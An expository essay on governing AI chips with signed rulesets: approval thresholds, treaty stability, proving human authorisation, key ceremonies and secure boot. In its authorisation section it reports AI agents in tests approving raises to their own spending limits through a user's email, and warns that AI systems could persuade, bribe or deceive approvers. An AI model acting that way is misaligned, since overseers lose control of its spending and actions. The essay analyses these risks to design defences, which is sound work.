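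Some people may prefer to keep the hostage problem, because a veto over the whole industry would mean that AI development could continue only with the consent of every major state. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this could seem justified for a technology that may affect everyone's survival. The veto would be easier to accept if it covered only chips used for research and development, while chips that run finished models, particularly in critical systems, kept running under their own permanent ruleset. Even then, the approver most willing to let the research chips stop would have the most bargaining power, and that approver might not be the one most concerned about safety.

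### The arithmetic for five approvers

Under k-of-n approval, blocking a change takes n − k + 1 refusals, because that leaves fewer than k willing approvers. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. Under 3-of-5 approval, for example, two refusals leave three willing signers, so the change goes through. The difference could matter in a negotiation over votes. If a change needs 67 votes out of 100, a state needs 34 votes to block it alone, whereas n − k gives 33.

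The threshold also determines how many approvers must cheat before two conflicting updates can both be valid. The two updates need a total of 2k signatures from n approvers, so at least 2k − n approvers must sign both. Under 2-of-5 approval, 2k − n is negative, so two separate pairs of approvers could put different rules on different chips without anyone signing both updates.

To compare the thresholds, suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting each approver's key, and each approver has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a change is needed. Both figures are illustrative, and for now we assume that what happens to one approver doesn't affect the chances for the others.

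| | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals needed to block a change | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Fewest double signers for two conflicting updates | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Chance that the attacker has enough keys | 1 in 860 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Chance that too few approvers are available | 0.9% | 8.1% | 41% |

Moving from 5-of-5 to 3-of-5 makes a successful theft about 3,700 times as likely, though still unlikely, but it cuts the chance that absences delay an urgent repair from 41% to less than 1%. If stolen keys are the only worry, unanimity looks like a poor choice. The better argument for it is political, because it is the only one of the three thresholds under which nobody can be outvoted.

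An approver can also permanently lose the ability to approve. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, an academic body whose members design systems of this kind, held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. Decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could collude. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports that one trustee irretrievably lost his part, so nobody could read the result. The association decided to repeat the election and require only two of the three parts. One lost part would then no longer block the count, but two trustees could collude.

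The association could at least vote again. Five approvers under a unanimity rule would be worse off, because replacing the lost key would need an update signed by all five. A majority could keep extending the old firmware, but nobody could change it, even to fix bugs. Someone could also destroy a key deliberately. Harack and colleagues point out that if a state's licences depend on five keys in five places, destroying any one of those places cuts off all its future licences.

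If a scheme let four approvers replace the fifth's key, they could also replace the key of an approver who merely disagreed with them. Petrie and Aarne note that an update can change who the approvers are and how many must sign. Under a plain 3-of-5 rule, three approvers could therefore sign an update that removed the other two. The threshold for other changes offers no more protection than the threshold for changing the list of approvers.

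Petrie and Aarne propose different thresholds for different kinds of update. For example, three signatures might be enough to move the cap anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27, while new firmware would need four. A chip can check that a number is within a range, but it cannot distinguish firmware that fixes a bug from firmware that adds a restriction, so even an urgent repair would need the higher threshold.

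Assuming that keys are compromised independently makes the scheme look safer than it would be. Suppose all five approvers keep their keys in the same model of device, with a 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every key at once, and each approver's overall risk stays at 5%. The chance that an attacker gets enough keys is then about 1.06% under 3-of-5 and 1.00% under 5-of-5, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. If the risks were independent, the chance under 5-of-5 would be 1 in 3.2 million.

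A crisis can also make all five approvers unavailable at once. If this accounts for 2 percentage points of each approver's 10% chance of being unavailable, the failure rate under 3-of-5 rises from 0.9% to about 2.5%. Under 5-of-5, it falls from 41% to 36%, because more of the absences happen at the same time.

Political ties can have the same effect as a shared flaw. If three of the five approvers answer to the same government, that government can obtain all the signatures a 3-of-5 rule requires with one order. Adding approvers improves protection only if they differ from the existing ones in equipment, legal jurisdiction and interests.

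### Limits on what approvers can do

Approvers who meet the threshold may still agree to an abusive change, so the scheme might bar them from making some decisions. The permanent baseline ruleset mentioned earlier is one such limit. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights and describe two forms. The chip could always allow any computation on a small enough cluster with a slow enough connection to the outside, or it could always allow specific workloads that the authorities had once signed as safe, such as running a particular model with particular safeguards.

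A baseline would make the other choices easier. If a data centre could keep working under restrictions after its ruleset expired, refusing to sign would be a weaker threat, and Aarne and Petrie think a separate extension procedure might become unnecessary. States could also accept being outvoted more easily if they could fall back on the baseline whenever they disliked a new rule. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would tolerate a baseline that kept them out of frontier research indefinitely.

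Because nobody can patch the baseline against an owner's will, a flaw in it could give owners a lasting way around the cap. For example, if the check on cluster size let an owner link many small clusters into a large one, the owner could deliberately let its ruleset expire, fall back to the baseline and train a model of any size. Signing a workload as permanently safe carries a similar risk, since people may discover what a model can do only long after its release. If each state could sign such permissions for itself, it could exempt itself from the common rules.

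Rules about future rules, as in davidad's original design, would limit the approvers more directly. They would help most in a voting system, where a minority needs protection from the majority. States would most want a rule that no future ruleset may favour or disadvantage a particular state, but defining this formally poses the same problem as defining a ban on kill switches. A numerical limit, such as a cap that can never go below 10^25, is easier to write. It works only if ordinary updates cannot change the code that enforces it, which also makes any mistake in that code or in the chosen number permanent.

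A ratchet is a rule that lets the ruleset become looser but never stricter. It needs hardly any special mechanism, because if updates are optional and the original rules never expire, owners will install only the updates that give them more freedom. No future government can then use the chips to impose new controls. But the approvers could raise the cap from 10^26 to 10^27 and never lower it to 10^25, whatever they learned about the risks. They also could not add a new enforcement mechanism later or make owners install a fix for a security flaw in the original firmware.

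Aarne and Petrie can imagine a ratchet working if the first ruleset is very strict. After a serious accident, governments might pause frontier development and introduce chips that block all workloads above a moderate size, except approved ones. These chips would go first to data centres that run finished models. Approvers would add more exceptions over time, and research would gradually move to the new chips. The weakness is that nobody can lower the initial size threshold, even though computations below it may become dangerous as algorithms improve. Newer chips could partly address this by not sharing advanced models with any chip that cannot attest to running later firmware.

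All three limits restrain approvers who would restrict too much. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) includes a limit on permitting too much. In its mathematical model, the people affected by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) vote on whether it may keep running. Supporters and objectors spend a voting currency, and the system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who spend 4 each score 100, while one objector who spends 36 scores 36, so the number of voters counts for more than the amount they spend. A signed licence then releases computing time according to the margin of support, up to a safety ceiling that no vote can raise.

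Starting the agent requires at least as large a margin of support as keeping it running, and the agent stops as soon as support falls below the margin for keeping it running. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm because they consider a market inappropriate for it, so their voting system is not a candidate for setting international limits on AI training. The ceiling could be useful for setting those limits, but it moves the problem of custody to whoever certifies how high it should be.

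### Whether states would keep to the agreement

Even a well-designed approval rule is of little use if a state does better by breaking the agreement. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two rival blocs. Either can secretly break the agreement to get ahead in AI. Once the other finds out, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. The result depends on three quantities:

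- U(W), the value a state puts on winning the race, where 1 is the value of the agreement continuing;
- P(doom), the probability that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides;
- P(W|D), the probability that the first side to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as zero, so the expected value of defecting is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). If this is below 1, defecting is worse than keeping to the agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a state that values winning at 1.5 and sees a 10% chance of catastrophe should keep to the agreement as long as its chance of winning by defecting first is below 74%.

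They also state that if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), the agreement is stable whatever the chance of winning. This does not follow from their own formula. If victory is certain, P(W|D) is 1, and defection is unattractive only if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1. The correct threshold is P(doom) above 1 − 1/U(W). For a state that values winning at 1.5, that is 33%, not 67%. The two thresholds coincide when U(W) is 2, and above that the published one is too low. For a state that values winning at 5, the published threshold is only 20%, so a 30% risk of catastrophe should be enough to deter it. But with an even chance of winning, that state would expect 5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.75 from defecting, well above 1. The error does not affect the 74% figure, which comes from the correct inequality.

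Even the corrected threshold overstates the case for the agreement. It implies that a high enough risk of catastrophe would deter a state certain of victory, but a state that far ahead could slow down and use some of its lead to work on safety. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this flaw in the model.

The conclusion is sensitive to how much states want to win. Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning, U(W), at 1.5 as a compromise. They estimate that a state which valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would put it between 2 and 10. With a 10% risk of catastrophe and an even race, defection becomes the better choice once U(W) passes about 2.2. Faster detection cannot help much, because it can at best make the race even. The 10% figure is also uncertain, and rests partly on a 2023 survey in which the median of 2,778 machine learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance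 of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The model depends on the risk that governments perceive, which may be quite different.

Counting defeat as zero makes the agreement look more stable than it is, as Aarne and Petrie also note, since most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. In their example, a state with a 70% chance of winning expects 0.945 from defecting, so it stays in. If it values losing at 0.3 instead of zero, it expects 1.026 and leaves. Persuading the leading state to join may be harder. With an 80% chance of winning the race and the example's other values, including zero for defeat, it would expect 1.08 outside the agreement. Its rival would have to offer concessions, possibly including extra voting power over the rules.

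The model illustrates the earlier argument that binding rules may be less stable than verification alone. With verification, the rival can respond quickly, which keeps the violator's chance of winning close to 50% and the value of defecting, in the example, near 0.68. Under binding rules, the violator has a head start while the rival's chips are still bound. If this raises the violator's chance of winning to 85%, a figure chosen for illustration, the value of defecting rises to 1.15.

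Two points favor binding rules, however. First, when an agreement based on verification collapses, both sides have large numbers of unrestricted chips that they can switch to dangerous work at once. The resulting race could be more destructive, although fear of that may itself discourage defection. Second, the model assumes that a state is already able to defect. Under binding rules most states would not be able to, because they would first have to break the chips' security on a large scale. Binding rules therefore probably make violations rarer but more damaging. Whether that is an improvement depends mainly on how likely someone is to find a flaw that opens every chip.

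The approval threshold affects how damaging such a violation would be. Suppose one of the five approvers has found a way round the rules on its own chips, and the others want to lift the limits on theirs to catch up. Under unanimity, the violator can veto the update that would lift those limits, and extending the old firmware only keeps them in place. Under 4-of-5, the other four can approve the update without the violator, and under 3-of-5 they can do so even if one of them sides with the violator. But lowering the threshold removes the veto that major states are likely to demand before they join, and a state that insists on a veto has to accept that a cheating rival would have one too.

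## Making sure that people gave the approval

A chip that requires three signatures out of five checks that the signatures are valid, but does not check whether people approved the request. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips asks for a cap of 10^27 operations and three valid signatures arrive. The chips would accept the change whether the approvers had read the request and agreed to it, an intruder had used their keys, or a busy official had let an AI agent handle routine requests.

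To count as human authorisation, an approval needs four things that a valid signature does not prove:

- identity: a particular, named person acted;
- true content: that person saw what the chips will actually run;
- freedom to refuse: nobody forced or tricked the person into agreeing;
- no substitute: software, including an AI agent, could not have acted instead.

No single technique provides all four, so a scheme has to combine several.

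| Technique | What it involves | What it mainly provides |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware module | A device signs without ever releasing the key | Identity, because the key is hard to copy |
| Physical presence | Someone presses a button or gives a fingerprint for each signature | No substitute |
| Split key | Several people each hold part of one key | Freedom to refuse, because coercing one person is not enough |
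| Separate signatures | Each approver signs with a different key | Identity, because the record shows whose key signed |
| Witnessed ceremony | People use the key together while others watch | Identity and no substitute |
| Reproducible build | Each approver rebuilds the firmware from its source code | True content |
| Public log | Chips accept only updates that anyone can look up | True content, because outsiders can check it too |
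| Waiting period | Chips apply an approved change only after a delay | Freedom to refuse, because approvers can still object |

### Keeping the key in one place

A hardware security module is a sealed device that generates a private key, keeps it inside and signs what an authorised user sends. An attacker who breaks into the office computer cannot copy the key, and if someone steals the module, its owner will notice.

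Intruders who broke into Nvidia in 2022 leaked two of the company's certificates for signing Windows software, along with their keys, and others soon used them to sign malware. The leaked keys were not the ones that sign GPU firmware. An expiry date is useful only if the device checking the signature enforces it. These certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them.

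Manufacturers can also install the wrong keys. In July 2024 the security firm Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models had shipped with test keys at the root of their secure boot, a problem it called PKfail. The private half of one test key had leaked, so anyone who had it could approve start-up software on the affected machines. Some test keys had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. AI chips would have the same fault if the factory forgot to replace its test keys with the five approvers' keys, however careful the approvers were. Inspectors should therefore read the public keys from randomly chosen finished chips and compare them with the ones the approvers have published.

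Keys can be lost as well as stolen. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places to guard against loss. To guard against theft, it proposes hardware modules, a quorum of independent parties, and different keys for different batches of chips. These aims conflict because each backup is another copy that could be stolen. In Petrie's main design, the factory builds the public key into the chip's circuits. This stops an attacker from replacing it, but also stops the rightful holders from replacing it after the private key is stolen.

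### Requiring a person at the device

A hardware module on a network will sign for any person or program with the right credentials. Many signing devices therefore wait until someone presses a button or gives a fingerprint.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such a device has to do. It considers a person who approves actions through a computer that an AI agent may control, and a service that must decide whether the person really approved. In the paper's tests, AI agents with access to a user's email often approved increases in their own spending limits.

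They define two properties. Completeness means that the service accepts what an honest person approves. Approval-binding means that no adversary can make the service accept an approval the person did not give. They prove that no protocol has both properties if only the person, the computer and the service take part. Roughly, this is because everything the person types passes through the computer, and an agent that controls the computer can attach that input to a different request.

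The person therefore needs a trusted device that the agent cannot reach. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the device must also be able to attest that it generated the signing key itself. Otherwise an agent could register a key stored in ordinary software without the service detecting it. They conclude that common tools such as authenticator apps and hardware wallets (devices that hold cryptocurrency keys) do not meet this requirement. Their prototype, Countersign, runs on ordinary iPhones and Android phones and relies on Apple and Google to vouch for the devices. Its core takes about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each app.

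In a chip scheme, the AI chip would take the place of the service. Before a chip trusted an approver's key, someone would have to check an attestation that the key is held in a device that signs only when a person is present. Whoever issues that attestation would become another party to trust. A Chinese approver is unlikely to accept Apple or Google in that role, so an international scheme would probably need its own device, or devices from several countries.

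Breckenridge and colleagues also define a strong version, which is meant to hold even when the person wants to hand approvals to an agent. An official in charge of chip rules who receives 40 requests a month will be tempted to do that. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that software cannot physically operate the device, although a determined person could build a machine to press the button. They also leave open whether the person reads the request, so a bored official could press the button 40 times in a row without reading anything.

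### Splitting one key or collecting several signatures

Nuclear weapons are a well-known example of separating possession of a device from permission to use it. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting them with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent the people guarding a weapon from arming it without a code from higher command. Military rules also require two people to be present. The lock accepts the correct code from anyone, so it depends on how well the organisation protects the code. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) repeat a claim that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000" for 15 years. The claim concerns a separate launch lock on Minuteman missiles, and the Air Force has denied it. But commanders who fear being unable to launch have a reason to choose an easy code. Approvers who fear delaying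 an urgent repair have a similar reason to share their passwords.

Splitting a key among several people enforces shared control through mathematics instead of rules. For example, a key can be split into five parts so that any three are enough to use it and any two reveal nothing about it. The American government used a simpler split for the Clipper chip, which it announced in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. Two federal agencies each held half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority to listen to a call needed both halves.

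Splitting the key between two agencies protected callers from a single dishonest custodian, but both agencies belonged to the same executive branch. Once investigators had combined the two halves, only official procedures limited what they did with the key. The split also did not protect against faults in the chip. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while blocking the government's access. The scheme attracted few customers, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

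Newer methods let the holders of a split key sign together without assembling the whole key. The chip then checks one signature against one public key, which keeps its code simple. The holders can also give new parts to new people without updating any chips, although they must make sure that former holders destroy their old parts. However, the signature normally does not show who took part. If three of the five approvers passed an abusive rule, the other two might be unable to prove which three it was.

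With separate signatures, the chip can record whose keys approved the change, and each approver can check the update on its own equipment. This suits governments that distrust one another. Splitting a key among several people is more useful inside each government, where one authority already decides who holds the parts. If a change needed three of five approvers, and each approver split its key so that two of three officials had to act, every change would need at least six officials.

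### The internet's root key ceremony

The internet's domain name system has a problem much like that of AI chips, because millions of machines in other people's hands trust one key and must sometimes accept a new one. The system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, use digital signatures to check that an answer is genuine. These checks all depend on a root key held by ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names.

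ICANN keeps the private key in hardware modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet's technical community, and at least three of them must take part before a module will sign anything. PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN* mentions another seven people, who share the backup, and five of them are needed to restore the key. In total, 21 people outside ICANN have a role.

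Normally, some of the volunteers meet four times a year for a signing ceremony. Staff follow a published script and broadcast the event, and auditors and other witnesses can attend. The root key signs only the working keys for the next quarter, which the American company Verisign uses for everyday signing. A Verisign representative reads out the hash of the company's request as a string of 32 words, and everyone in the room can compare it with the hash on the screen.

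The ceremony is good evidence that named people acted and knew what they were signing, but it is weaker protection against ICANN itself. The volunteers hold the keys to deposit boxes containing their credentials, but ICANN staff control the buildings and the safes. In February 2020 a lock failed and a locksmith had to drill the safe open. In principle, dishonest staff could drill their way to the credentials too, but the arrangement is tamper-evident in that this would be hard to hide from the cameras and auditors.

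When the pandemic kept people from attending in April 2020, several volunteers sent their box keys to ICANN's staff, who carried out the ceremony while the volunteers watched by video. The staff signed nine months of working keys instead of the usual three, to delay the next ceremony. ICANN describes attendance in this period as remote-only. The ceremony still had witnesses, but those volunteers no longer had physical control of their credentials. The approvers of chip rules should decide in advance what they would accept in such an emergency, because they may have little time to negotiate during one.

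Replacing the root key takes years. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) gives the key's intended life as about five years, but the first two keys each served for about eight. Wessels and Arends write in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that ICANN postponed the first replacement by a year, to October 2018. A slide presentation from the Finnish network operators' group NOG.fi shows that ICANN generated another key in 2023, then abandoned it because its hardware modules were reaching the end of their supported life. ICANN generated the present key in 2024.

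IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives 11 January 2025 as the date for ICANN to publish the new key in the root zone, the system's top-level directory, and 11 October 2026 as the date to start signing with it. In July 2026 ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the key. ICANN made the switch on schedule. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says ICANN was looking into reports of problems on some systems and plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

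If 5% of the 100,000 chips failed to adopt a new approver's key, 5,000 of them might need a visit from an engineer. A scheme for AI chips also could not wait two years to replace a stolen key. The easiest way to prepare is to store a spare public key for each approver on every chip at the factory and keep the matching private keys offline.

### Checking what the signature covers

In February 2025 thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, after several authorised signers approved a transaction other than the one they were shown. The signers were real people, each with their own key on a separate hardware device, so Bybit had met the requirements for identity and physical presence. It had not met the requirement that signers see the true content of what they approve.

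Requiring more signatures does little if every signer relies on the same display, or if all the approvers' key devices share a flaw. Each signing device therefore needs its own screen, which must show something the approver can understand. "Raise cap from 10^26 to 10^27" is easy to check, but a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters, is useful only if the approver knows from another source what it should be.

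For firmware, a reproducible build can let approvers confirm that the file they are asked to sign came from the source code they read. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because the tools insert dates or other details of the machine they run on, and this makes the file's origin hard to check. A reproducible build removes these differences, so each of the five approvers can compile the source on its own computers, calculate the hash and compare it with the one on the signing device. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, already builds most of its software this way.

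Matching hashes show only that the file was built from the source code. A flaw in the source code will be in everyone's copy. If everyone uses the same compromised compiler, anything it adds will be in every copy too. A chipmaker would also have to show its source code to the approvers, including foreign governments, which it may be reluctant to do.

### Public logs and waiting periods

A public log is a list of approved updates that anyone can read. Its operator combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash, so removing or altering an old entry changes that hash. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes several such systems. In one, CHAINIAC, developers sign a release and submit it to a group of witness servers, which sign it too.

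A log would help prevent the secret extensions of old firmware discussed earlier. If chips accept an update or extension only with proof that it is in the log, a secret signature is useless. Approvers then also don't need to prove that they never signed something, which is hard to do. An operator could still show a hidden data centre a false copy of the log. Requiring signatures from several independent witnesses makes this harder, because they would have to join the deception.

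A waiting period gives people time to act on what they find in the log. The domain name system already has one. Its technical standard, as quoted by APNIC, requires a resolver to wait at least 30 days and see a new root key at least twice before trusting it. If a thief used a stolen root key to introduce another key, ICANN would have a month to notice and revoke the stolen one. On AI chips, a delay would give an approver who signed under pressure, or who never signed, time to report it. The chips would also need a way to cancel a pending change, perhaps with the signatures of any two approvers.

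The delay is a problem when a change is urgent. If the approvers lower the cap and the chips wait 30 days, the company has time to complete one more 29-day run at the old cap. Publishing a security fix 30 days before the chips install it also reveals the flaw to attackers. One compromise is to make the delay depend on the number of signatures. A change with three signatures might wait 30 days, while one with all five would take effect at once, so an intruder would need all five keys to avoid the delay.

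### Permission that has to be renewed

Operating licences require people to act for the chips to keep running, whereas the mechanisms described so far require them to act only to change something. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a "crypto drip", an idea they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, in which a GPU stops unless it receives a steady supply of digital tokens. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would share them among its chips. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut the project down by issuing no more.

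Aguirre describes his own version in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. A "governor" licenses a certain amount of training or use, after which the user needs new permission. If the amounts are small, renewal is almost continuous. By default the governor would be the company that sells the chips, but Aguirre notes that a chip could instead require signed messages from several governors (k-of-n approval applied to licences).

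Short licences help people keep control because the chips stop if nobody renews them. An AI system that forged one ordinary approval could benefit from it indefinitely, but with short licences it would have to keep forging new ones. This advantage shrinks if a computer issues the licences automatically, as it would have to at any realistic scale. Petrie's design puts thousands of small checking circuits in each chip. One of Petrie's calculations uses round figures of 1,000 circuits a chip and two licences a day for each circuit. At that rate, the company's 100,000 chips would need 200 million licences a day, or about 2,300 a second, which is too many for people to consider individually. Petrie treats how to decide on authorisations as outside the paper's scope.

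Chandra and colleagues' voting scheme for AI agents also ends in a signed licence. People decide slowly, once per licence period, and the chip enforces the result quickly and without a network connection. Chandra and colleagues also say that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority. If one administrator holds it, that person can ignore the result of any vote. They suggest giving the key to a group of representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent, but do not choose between them.

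The five approvers could combine these ideas by signing a mandate once a month. The mandate would name a licence server, the chips it may serve and the highest cap it may grant, and each chip would check both the mandate and the server's licence. People would then make about 12 decisions a year, and the server would make billions of small ones within the limits they set. Someone who stole the server's key could use it only until the mandate ran out, and could not grant a cap higher than the mandate allows.

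Such a mandate still depends on the people who sign it. In Chandra and colleagues' scheme, only verified people can vote, but the AI agent could influence voters by persuading them, making its support look broader than it is, or behaving well while they judge it. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and warn that small groups with too much power become targets. More approvers and longer delays make this kind of manipulation harder, but an approver whom an AI system has deceived can still pass every check on identity and presence and give a valid signature.

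### Can people review the updates in time?

A serious objection to all these techniques is that people may be unable to understand what they approve. AI systems can write firmware faster than anyone can read it. At 300 lines an hour, an illustrative rate for careful reading, one reviewer would need about 33 hours for an update of 10,000 lines and more than eight working weeks for one of 100,000. An approver facing a deadline may trust a summary instead, especially if the last 20 updates were harmless.

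Tegmark and Omohundro reply that people do not need to read the code. An AI system could write the code together with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification, and people would need to understand only the specification and the proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs since 2023, which strengthens this reply. The approach works best for narrow properties, such as a guarantee that an update leaves the signature check unchanged, and less well for a ban on kill switches, which nobody yet knows how to write as a formal specification.

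Another remedy is to keep most changes small. If the cap is a number stored separately from the firmware, approvers can change it without reviewing code. New firmware would then be needed less often, and a small guarantee processor should need less of it than a whole GPU. This seems the most dependable remedy because it does not require reviewers to work faster.

Approvers can also use AI systems to search an update for suspicious parts, and read those parts themselves. This saves time, but if all five use the same model, one blind spot or one successful manipulation could affect every signature. They would be safer using models from different developers, and no approver should use the model that wrote the update.

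Finally, the approvers could refuse to sign an update until they have read it, as long as they can extend the old rules in the meantime. This works well when the company wants a higher cap, because waiting mainly delays its plans, but poorly when someone has found a flaw that lets owners bypass the cap. For that case, the approvers could review and sign a strict temporary ruleset in advance, which any two of them could switch on for 14 days. Two approvers could misuse this power, so the chips would have to block a second activation until all five had agreed to it. Reviewers would then have two weeks to read the repair, and a false alarm would restrict the company's computing for at most that long.

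## Building a chip that accepts only approved rules

After the approvers sign a new ruleset, each of the company's 100,000 chips has to check the signatures on its own. The chips are in the company's building and use power and network connections that the company controls.

Chipmakers already sell devices that refuse unsigned firmware, and two open designs show how such devices work. Caliptra is a small root of trust that chipmakers embed in larger chips, such as processors and GPUs. The hardware consortium CHIPS Alliance (2024) publishes Caliptra's specification, with contributions from AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. OpenTitan, which began at Google, is a design for a security chip.

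### From power-on to a running ruleset

An owner can rewrite the memory that stores a chip's firmware, so the chip has to check the firmware every time it starts. Suppose version 7 of the ruleset caps training runs at 10^26 operations, and the approvers have just signed version 8, which lowers the cap to 10^25. If the ruleset were part of Caliptra's firmware, version 8 would go through these steps:

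1. Power reaches the chip, and boot code that the factory built into the circuits runs before any other code.
2. The boot code hashes the list of the manufacturer's public keys that comes with the firmware. It compares the result with a fingerprint in the chip's fuses, which are tiny links that the factory can blow once and nobody can restore. It also checks that no fuse marks the chosen key as revoked.
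3. It checks the manufacturer's and the owner's signatures on the firmware's header. The header contains a hash of a table of contents, and the table contains hashes of the firmware itself, so the signatures cover every part.
4. It compares the firmware's version number with a counter in the fuses and refuses any lower number, even if the signatures are valid.
5. It records the firmware's hash and then starts the firmware.
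6. When a remote inspector asks, the chip signs a statement containing the recorded hashes.

The chip has to copy the firmware into its internal memory before checking it, as Caliptra does. Otherwise the owner could present an approved file for the check and swap in an altered one before the chip ran it.

Fuses make these checks hard to reverse, but a chip has a limited supply of them. CHIPS Alliance requires the version counter to reach at least 64 and expects chipmakers to use it sparingly. If a new rule used up one step every month, a 64-step counter would run out after five years and four months. The newer Caliptra 2.1 has a counter with 128 bits. The approvers can save steps by advancing the counter only when an older version becomes unacceptable, for example after they lower the cap or repair a flaw. If they raise the cap, a chip that goes back to the older, stricter version does no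 harm. Caliptra also has room for only four of the manufacturer's conventional signing keys, so a scheme built this way could replace a stolen key three times.

Another fuse turns off the version check. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* reserves this fuse for development and manufacturing devices. Caliptra's attestation covers the fuse's setting, so an inspector can confirm that the check is still on.

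Attestation in Caliptra also covers part of the chip's history. A chip can load new firmware without restarting, and a report on the current firmware alone would not show what ran before. Caliptra therefore keeps a second record and adds the hash of each version it loads. Later firmware cannot erase this record, so an inspector can use it to tell whether a chip now on version 8 has run version 7 since it last started. A full restart clears the record, so the inspector also needs to know when the last full restart happened.

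An attestation has consequences only if someone acts on it. Rajwade (2026), in *Silicon-Level Sovereignty*, gives the example of Microsoft's cloud, where a machine that fails attestation cannot run customers' work.

### How two signatures divide control

Caliptra and OpenTitan both use a manufacturer's signature and an owner's signature, but they combine them differently. In Caliptra, both parties sign the same firmware, so neither can change it alone. (If the factory or owner has not stored a fingerprint of the owner's key in the fuses, the chip accepts whichever owner's key comes with the firmware and reports it in its attestation.)

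In OpenTitan, the manufacturer and the owner control different layers of software. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the manufacturer signs the code that runs straight after the fixed boot code. That code then checks the owner's signature on the next layer. The owner can freely change its own software but not the layer beneath it.

In a scheme for AI chips, the approvers would take the manufacturer's place. Under Caliptra's arrangement, they could not install a kill switch without the company's signature, but the company could also block version 8 by refusing to sign it. OpenTitan's arrangement would be better for enforcing a rule, because the approvers would control the layer containing the cap and the company only the software above it. But the company would have no technical protection against an abusive rule, so it would matter more who the approvers are.

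OpenTitan also lets an owner sell a chip without the manufacturer's help. The current owner signs a command that unlocks the chip, and the buyer installs its own keys. The command must include a nonce, a random number that the chip generated for this purpose, so nobody can reuse an old command. OpenTitan gives the owner separate keys for approving a configuration, unlocking the chip and completing a transfer. The owner can then keep the most valuable key offline and require several people to act together to use it. If the company sold its data centre, the buyer would gain control of the upper layers, but the cap would still apply.

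### Counting the approvers' signatures

Caliptra and OpenTitan check signatures from one manufacturer and one owner, whereas a flexHEG device has to count how many approvers have signed. The table applies Petrie and Aarne's k-of-n algorithm, introduced earlier, to version 8 of a file. There are five approvers, A to E, and at least three must sign (k = 3). Each signature is labelled with its signer's name.

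| Signature submitted | What the chip does | Approvers counted |
|---|---|---|
| A's, on version 8 | Accepts it | 1 |
| A's, on version 8 again | Skips it as a repeat | 1 |
| X's, on version 8 | Skips it because X is not on the list | 1 |
| B's, on version 7 | Rejects it because the file's hash is different | 1 |
| C's, on version 8 | Accepts it | 2 |
| D's, on version 8 | Accepts it and approves the update | 3 |

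The algorithm is short enough to audit in an afternoon, but it doesn't check whether the stored list of approvers and the value of k are valid. It counts names, not keys, so if the list contained the same public key under two names, one person could count twice. If a mistaken update set k to 6 with only five approvers, the chip would never accept another update, including one to fix the mistake. Before installing a new list, the chip should therefore check that every key is different and that k is between 1 and n.

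### What the approvers have to sign

The signed message should contain the fields in this table as well as the firmware, because the chip needs that information too.

| Field | In the example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of message | New ruleset | Someone presents a signature meant for a test or a licence as approval of an update |
| Version number | 8 | The company returns to version 7 and its higher cap |
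| Expiry date | 180 days after signing | An outdated rule stays valid indefinitely |
| Covered devices | All chips of this design | An exception meant for one laboratory works on every chip |
| Approvers and threshold | A to E, any three | Chips disagree about who may sign the next update |

OpenTitan can limit a signature to certain devices. The chip reads its identity number from its hardware and hashes it together with the firmware. A signature made for one chip fails on every other chip because their identity numbers produce different hashes. The signer can also use only part of the number, so that the signature works on a group of chips, or add a condition about the chip's state.

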